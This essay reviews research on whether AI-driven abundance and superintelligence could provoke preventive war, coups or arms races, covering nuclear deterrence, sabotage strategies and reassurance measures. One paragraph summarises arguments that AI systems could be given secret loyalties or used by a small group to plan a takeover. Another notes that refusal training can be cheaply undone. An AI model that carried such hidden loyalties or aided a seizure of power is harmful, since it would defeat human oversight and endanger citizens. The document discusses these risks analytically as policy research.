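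States have made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the French navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 curbed an American building program that would soon have made the US navy stronger than Britain's, and 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones were scrapped. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority that could inspect and fine them. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases have left no record, because states that expect trouble often restrain themselves without negotiating.

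Chadefaux also explains when such bargains fail. Some kinds of power come in lumps, such as a first nuclear weapon, so a state cannot give up just the right amount. A rising state may also care less about the future than its rival does, and so refuse to make a sacrifice now for peace later. The most awkward case for abundance is when wealth and power are the same thing. A government can scrap ships and still grow rich, but if its whole economy is a source of military strength, it can reassure its rivals only by staying poorer. He doubts that China would slow its growth for this purpose.

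Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising state that can remove a trade barrier and so enlarge the market it shares with a declining one. The declining state may respond with a preventive war, mainly a trade war of tariffs and embargoes, though the model also allows for a military one. A war would leave the barrier in place for good, so the winner would inherit a smaller market. The rising state may therefore keep the barrier until the power shift is over and then remove it. Both states are poorer in the meantime, but they avoid a conflict that would leave them worse off.

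This peace is harder to keep when the winner of a war could expect a larger market. Liu and Wen use the model to explain why the United States tolerated China's rise before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 but started a trade war in 2018, when far more trade was at stake. Their explanation is plausible, but by their own account the power shift also accelerated in those years and the cost of confronting China fell, so the example does not isolate the effect of a larger market. They also assume that the winner takes the whole market forever, and no real trade war has come close to that.

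Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reach a different conclusion about secrecy in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that most large, rapid power shifts come from military programs that governments choose to start. If a rival can see the program, the threat of a preventive attack deters the government from starting it. War becomes possible when the program can be hidden, because a government may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival, knowing this, may act on weak evidence and attack a state that has no such program. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example.

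Their argument applies less neatly to growth that a government would want even if it brought no bargaining advantage. A threat of attack can persuade a state to give up a weapon it wanted only for bargaining, but is less likely to persuade it to give up a tenfold increase in income. A rival that sees the increase coming may still conclude that it has to act.

### Sharing wealth inside a country

Groups within a country can also distrust each other's promises. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why European elites gave poorer citizens the vote. During unrest, the poor could threaten a revolution, and elites could offer to tax themselves to prevent it. But the poor had reason to expect the payments to stop once the danger passed. The vote made the offer believable because it gave the poor a lasting say over taxes.

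Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about the nineteenth century has an uncomfortable implication for AI. Ordinary people have power partly because the rich need workers and governments need soldiers. If machines could do both jobs, elites could ignore a strike and put down a revolt without persuading anyone to fire on a crowd. Citizens would then be in the position of the declining state, unable to hold elites to even a sincere promise to share the new wealth. The vote would protect them only while those who controlled the machines respected elections.

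Elites might share their wealth anyway, since it would cost them little. Qatar's rulers provide generously for citizens whose labor contributes little to the country's gas income. But they give those citizens only a limited say in government, and they are far less generous to the migrants who make up most of the population.

Struggles at home can also lead to war abroad. Powell models a ruling faction that must give its domestic rivals a share of the country's resources to stop them from rebelling. If winning a war would help the faction stay in office, it may prefer to fight even though war destroys some of the country's resources, because it could keep a larger share of what is left.

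Suppose the country has a 0.7 chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the stake, and victory would raise the faction's chance of staying in power from 0.5 to 0.9. No peaceful settlement satisfies both the faction and the foreign state if λ is 0.1, but some do if λ is 0.45, because the faction then loses much less by leaving office. The size of the stake does not affect this result. AI could reduce λ by making rebellion harder, and rulers would then have more reason to fight abroad to stay in power.

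The historical record on wealth is more encouraging. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), John Londregan and Keith Poole studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They estimated the economy's effect on coups and coups' effect on the economy together, to avoid mistaking one for the other. Coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. Economic growth also made coups less likely, while a past coup made another more likely. Londregan and Poole found no comparable effect of coups on growth.

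If wealth itself prevents coups, perhaps because soldiers and officials in rich countries have comfortable lives to lose, abundance should make coups rarer. But coups may also be rare in rich countries because their economies have depended on many skilled people, who can refuse to work for a usurper. Londregan and Poole's data cannot separate the two explanations, because every rich country they studied relied on human workers and soldiers.

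In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for that cooperation. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone who helps build such systems could give them a secret loyalty that lasts after other people start using them. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover or gain control of weapons. These arguments about what future systems would make possible are weaker evidence than three decades of data on actual coups. But a plotter in 1982 still had to find soldiers willing to take part, and any one of them could have warned the government.

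## Would advanced AI shift military power enough to cause war?

AI might also let a state do without the goodwill of other states. Some people expect that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others and keep that position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *the free world must prevail*, part of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that those who had superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those who did not. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers quickly completing decades' worth of military research.

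### A promise that nobody could enforce

States keep treaties partly because they would lose trade and military cooperation by breaking them. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that a state with a decisive advantage could ignore such penalties. If a state with superintelligence could guarantee to share the resulting abundance and leave its rivals alone, Delaney thinks they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. Without a guarantee, their survival would depend on that state's goodwill, so they may have reason to attack before it builds superintelligence. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem behind preventive war, because the leading state's future power would be almost unlimited.

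Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone had superintelligence. A reader who had looked into the question for some time replied that the chance was below 10%. Neither figure comes from a formal model, and much of the disagreement is about nuclear weapons.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to build superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, its supporters' premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and they assume that governments know this. China and Russia would then have as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals overlooked the project's importance, never learned of it or expected to win the race themselves. But governments that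 understood the stakes would not overlook its importance, such a large project would be hard to hide, and a rival that expected to win would probably be close behind.

A rival might still hesitate to attack a nuclear power, but Katzke and Futerman think it could judge that a limited strike, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, would lead only to a limited war. They also note that in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls for "robust military superiority" and hopes for an "eternal 1991". He offers to share AI's benefits too, but the Chinese or Russian government would have to weigh that offer against the plan for superiority.

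### Peace through mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by secretly corrupting its training runs or, if necessary, destroying its data centers. They believe this situation will arise by default and that governments should make it more stable.

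Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims, using China as the state that falls behind, and estimates how likely each is. The first is that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%). The second is that China will then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60%). The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one person's judgment, but they imply that even someone who finds the logic strong should not count on the prediction coming true.

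Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Each would also struggle to know when to strike, because AI development has no obvious threshold like a missile launch. Each side would search the other's progress for signs of danger and might start a war by mistake. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russia, for example, does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, which probably makes it more careful. China could also begin with cyberattacks and escalate slowly, which would show the United States how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate. However, uncertainty about what a rival will tolerate can itself lead to war.

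Countries might sabotage each other even if cooperation would make both richer. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China grow fastest if they cooperate, yet both choose sabotage. The model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates.

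Katzke and Futerman think the choice between racing and restraint is more like a trust dilemma, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to. Suppose a country values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. It will hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, it would race whatever it expected. Katzke and Futerman believe winning is worth less than joint restraint because the winner could lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to whoever controlled the AI.

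A trust dilemma is easier to escape if each country can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are already so alike that inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets. Abundance could make inspection harder, because an economy that ran on AI would have many large data centers where a country could hide a project.

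### Why a richer state still could not safely invade a nuclear one

In another chapter of that volume, Fearon argues that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, is unlikely to overturn the effects of nuclear weapons. He begins with Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on its population, economy and allies. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, and its economy is minuscule beside either, yet it is quite safe from invasion. The United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has not been able to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

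A better army changes little if the target can retaliate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that conquering a country is worth 10 and an invasion has a 60% chance of success, for an expected value of 6. If AI makes success certain, the expected value rises to 10. But if the country also has a 20% chance of destroying the invader's cities, worth 100, the expected value is −14 without AI and −10 with it. If growth then makes both the prize and the cities ten times as valuable, the expected value with AI falls to −100. Even with a perfect army, the invader gains on average only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%.

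AI would therefore have to protect the attacker's cities from a secure second strike, the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after suffering a first strike. One way would be to destroy the other side's weapons before it could use them. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads, and hit them all at almost the same time. Suppose there are 200 such targets and each strike has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others. The attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying all of them. At 99.9% per target, the chance would be 82%.

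Fearon argues mainly that nobody could test such an operation in advance. An AI system might estimate that each strike was 99.9% reliable, but its owners could not run a realistic trial to check whether the true figure was 99%. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons at random. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior.

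A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would probably disable them only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect much of the equipment from outside networks. For messages that must travel by radio, Fearon suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. The tables are more reassuring than the encryption because AI may become very good at breaking ciphers but cannot deduce a random list it has never seen.

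The other way to prevent retaliation would be a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks this is even less likely, because an enemy could overwhelm a missile shield with decoys and weapons that change course unpredictably. It could also avoid the shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country or using undersea drones. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it was concerned about American missile defenses.

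If Fearon is right, AI could make a country enormously richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In the previous section's example of a growing total, the declining state kept the peace when growth did not weaken it.

Protection from conquest does not remove the motive for preventive war, because on Fearon's own account a declining state fears the terms of peace rather than invasion. He answers that a nuclear state can also resist coercion over its vital interests by threatening to use its weapons or by raising the risk of escalation. In such a dispute, how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its conventional strength. This argument seems persuasive when a government's survival is at stake, but less so for disputes over trade terms or distant territory.

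Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and AI could make these countries easier to conquer. It could also help a nuclear power seize territory that its rival would not risk a nuclear war to defend. Fearon gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses, however, that AI will favor defenders in conventional war because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground.

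Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also doubts that superior intelligence would bring easy victories. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a plan that could have led to disaster if French and British generals had understood it sooner. Weisiger argues that an AI system might find the best plan available, but that carrying it out would still be a gamble. In Ukraine, both sides have countered better drones with jamming and even simple nets. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than military weakness, so winning battles may not be enough to gain the political control that a decisive strategic advantage implies.

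These examples come from wars between people, which limits what they show about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) criticize Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Fearon does set aside some possibilities, such as AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders, because no sensible policy could guard against them. But not knowing what superintelligence could do should also worry an attacker, whose leaders would have to risk their cities on an untested plan they might not understand.

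### What leaders believe

A government might attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the volume, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on what it can actually do. A government could attack with cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations of researchers or missile strikes. Some of these cost little and are hard to trace, so a government might try them even with a small chance of success. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI program in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it has less to lose.

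Governments also have reasons for restraint. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy its work and then put the technology to better use, in which case attacking American laboratories would be counterproductive. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States and China going to war over activity that looks harmless. They would worry more if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Nuclear weapons do not guarantee that a frightened government will hold back, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

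Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven across fields, with no single moment when one country pulls decisively ahead. Powell's model implies that this would reduce the risk of war by giving states time to adjust to the shift in power. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that progress will be gradual, because AI already does much of the programming used to build new AI and could speed up its own development.

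Weisiger argues that military AI will destabilize politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Mueller accordingly advises a country that is ahead to avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces. But governments have limited influence over such claims, because AI companies have a financial interest in telling investors that their products will transform the world.

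Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in October 2026 that gives some grounds for calm. They find little public evidence that China is racing toward superintelligence, and they do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. Most reports that Mazarr has seen suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. However, public behavior is a poor guide to secret plans, and Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

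### Reassuring a rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive advantage. They think this would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would get such an advantage and want to use it. But real governments would probably be unsure of both, and might doubt that a decisive advantage was possible at all.

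Suppose that a preventive war would do a rival 2 units of harm and that American domination would do it 10. The rival will wait if it thinks the chance of domination is below 20%. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 90% chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The combined chance is 22.5%, so the rival attacks. If reassurance reduces the last figure to 60%, the combined chance falls to 15% and the rival waits. An American promise not to use such an advantage can therefore help prevent war even if the rival only partly believes it.

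The United States could try to make its promises believable through costly signals, which are actions that an insincere government would be less willing to take. Spending money to show goodwill would not work well, because an aggressive government would willingly spend just as much. It would gain more than a restrained government from avoiding a preventive war, since it could dominate everyone later.

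Tying hands means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise, for example by staking the country's reputation on it in public. In Patell and Guest's basic model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. If domination is worth 8 and the loss of reputation is worth 3, the government still gains 5 by breaking its word. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Penalties that matter today may mean little to a state that has become much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem.

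Abundance makes the problem worse when the penalty is a sum of money. One proposal is for the United States to deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it for breaking its promise. Suppose the world's output is 1 today and the United States deposits 0.5. If domination would bring it an extra 40% of tomorrow's output, the deposit is large enough to restrain it as long as tomorrow's output stays below 1.25. But if output grows to 10, domination would bring it 4, so the deposit would have to be at least four times the world's output today.

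Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. The United States would have to agree to larger deposits when it was already stronger, so they could fail for the same reason as the original promise. It could instead house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked, unless the United States seized them first.

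The deposit example assumes that the value of domination keeps rising with output. A modest deposit might be enough if a rich country's wants could be satisfied, as Drexler's argument requires, but not if its government wanted control for its own sake.

Even a penalty that works today may fail later because intentions change. An election can bring a different government to power, and the same leaders might become more aggressive once they are able to dominate other states. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Delaney hopes that AI could make lie detection good enough to show whether leaders sincerely intend to keep a treaty. That would help with private information, but a sincere leader cannot guarantee what a successor will do or be sure of resisting a temptation no one has faced before.

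Foreclosure guarantees would make domination impossible, so they would not depend on anyone's intentions. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the necessary abilities, or that refused to help overthrow foreign governments even when ordered to. But developers do not yet know how to make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with full access to a model can cheaply undo some of the usual refusal training. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without these limits. Even a harmless-looking research system might invent technology that people could use as a weapon, or help build a successor that would not refuse.

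Patell and Guest think simpler restrictions may be easier to check. For example, a missile that shuts down inside a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location, whereas a weapon designed not to fire first has to determine who started the war. Such limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the American arsenal. Patell and Guest see more immediate value in combining weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy, public rules for military AI and a larger role for Congress in decisions about war.

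*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that requires less trust. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, aiming to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes rather than to win the race or slow it down. These measures would make an attack less likely to succeed and therefore less tempting. Mazarr similarly favors spreading out and protecting data centers, combined with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development.

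Protecting American data centers would remove one possible way of reassuring China. If China could easily destroy them, it might feel safer allowing the United States to get ahead, since it could still intervene later. Mueller recognizes that a country cannot make itself as safe as possible from attack while also using its vulnerability to reassure others. Protecting the data centers is less likely to alarm China if, as Fearon expects, China's nuclear weapons would still protect it after the United States pulled ahead.
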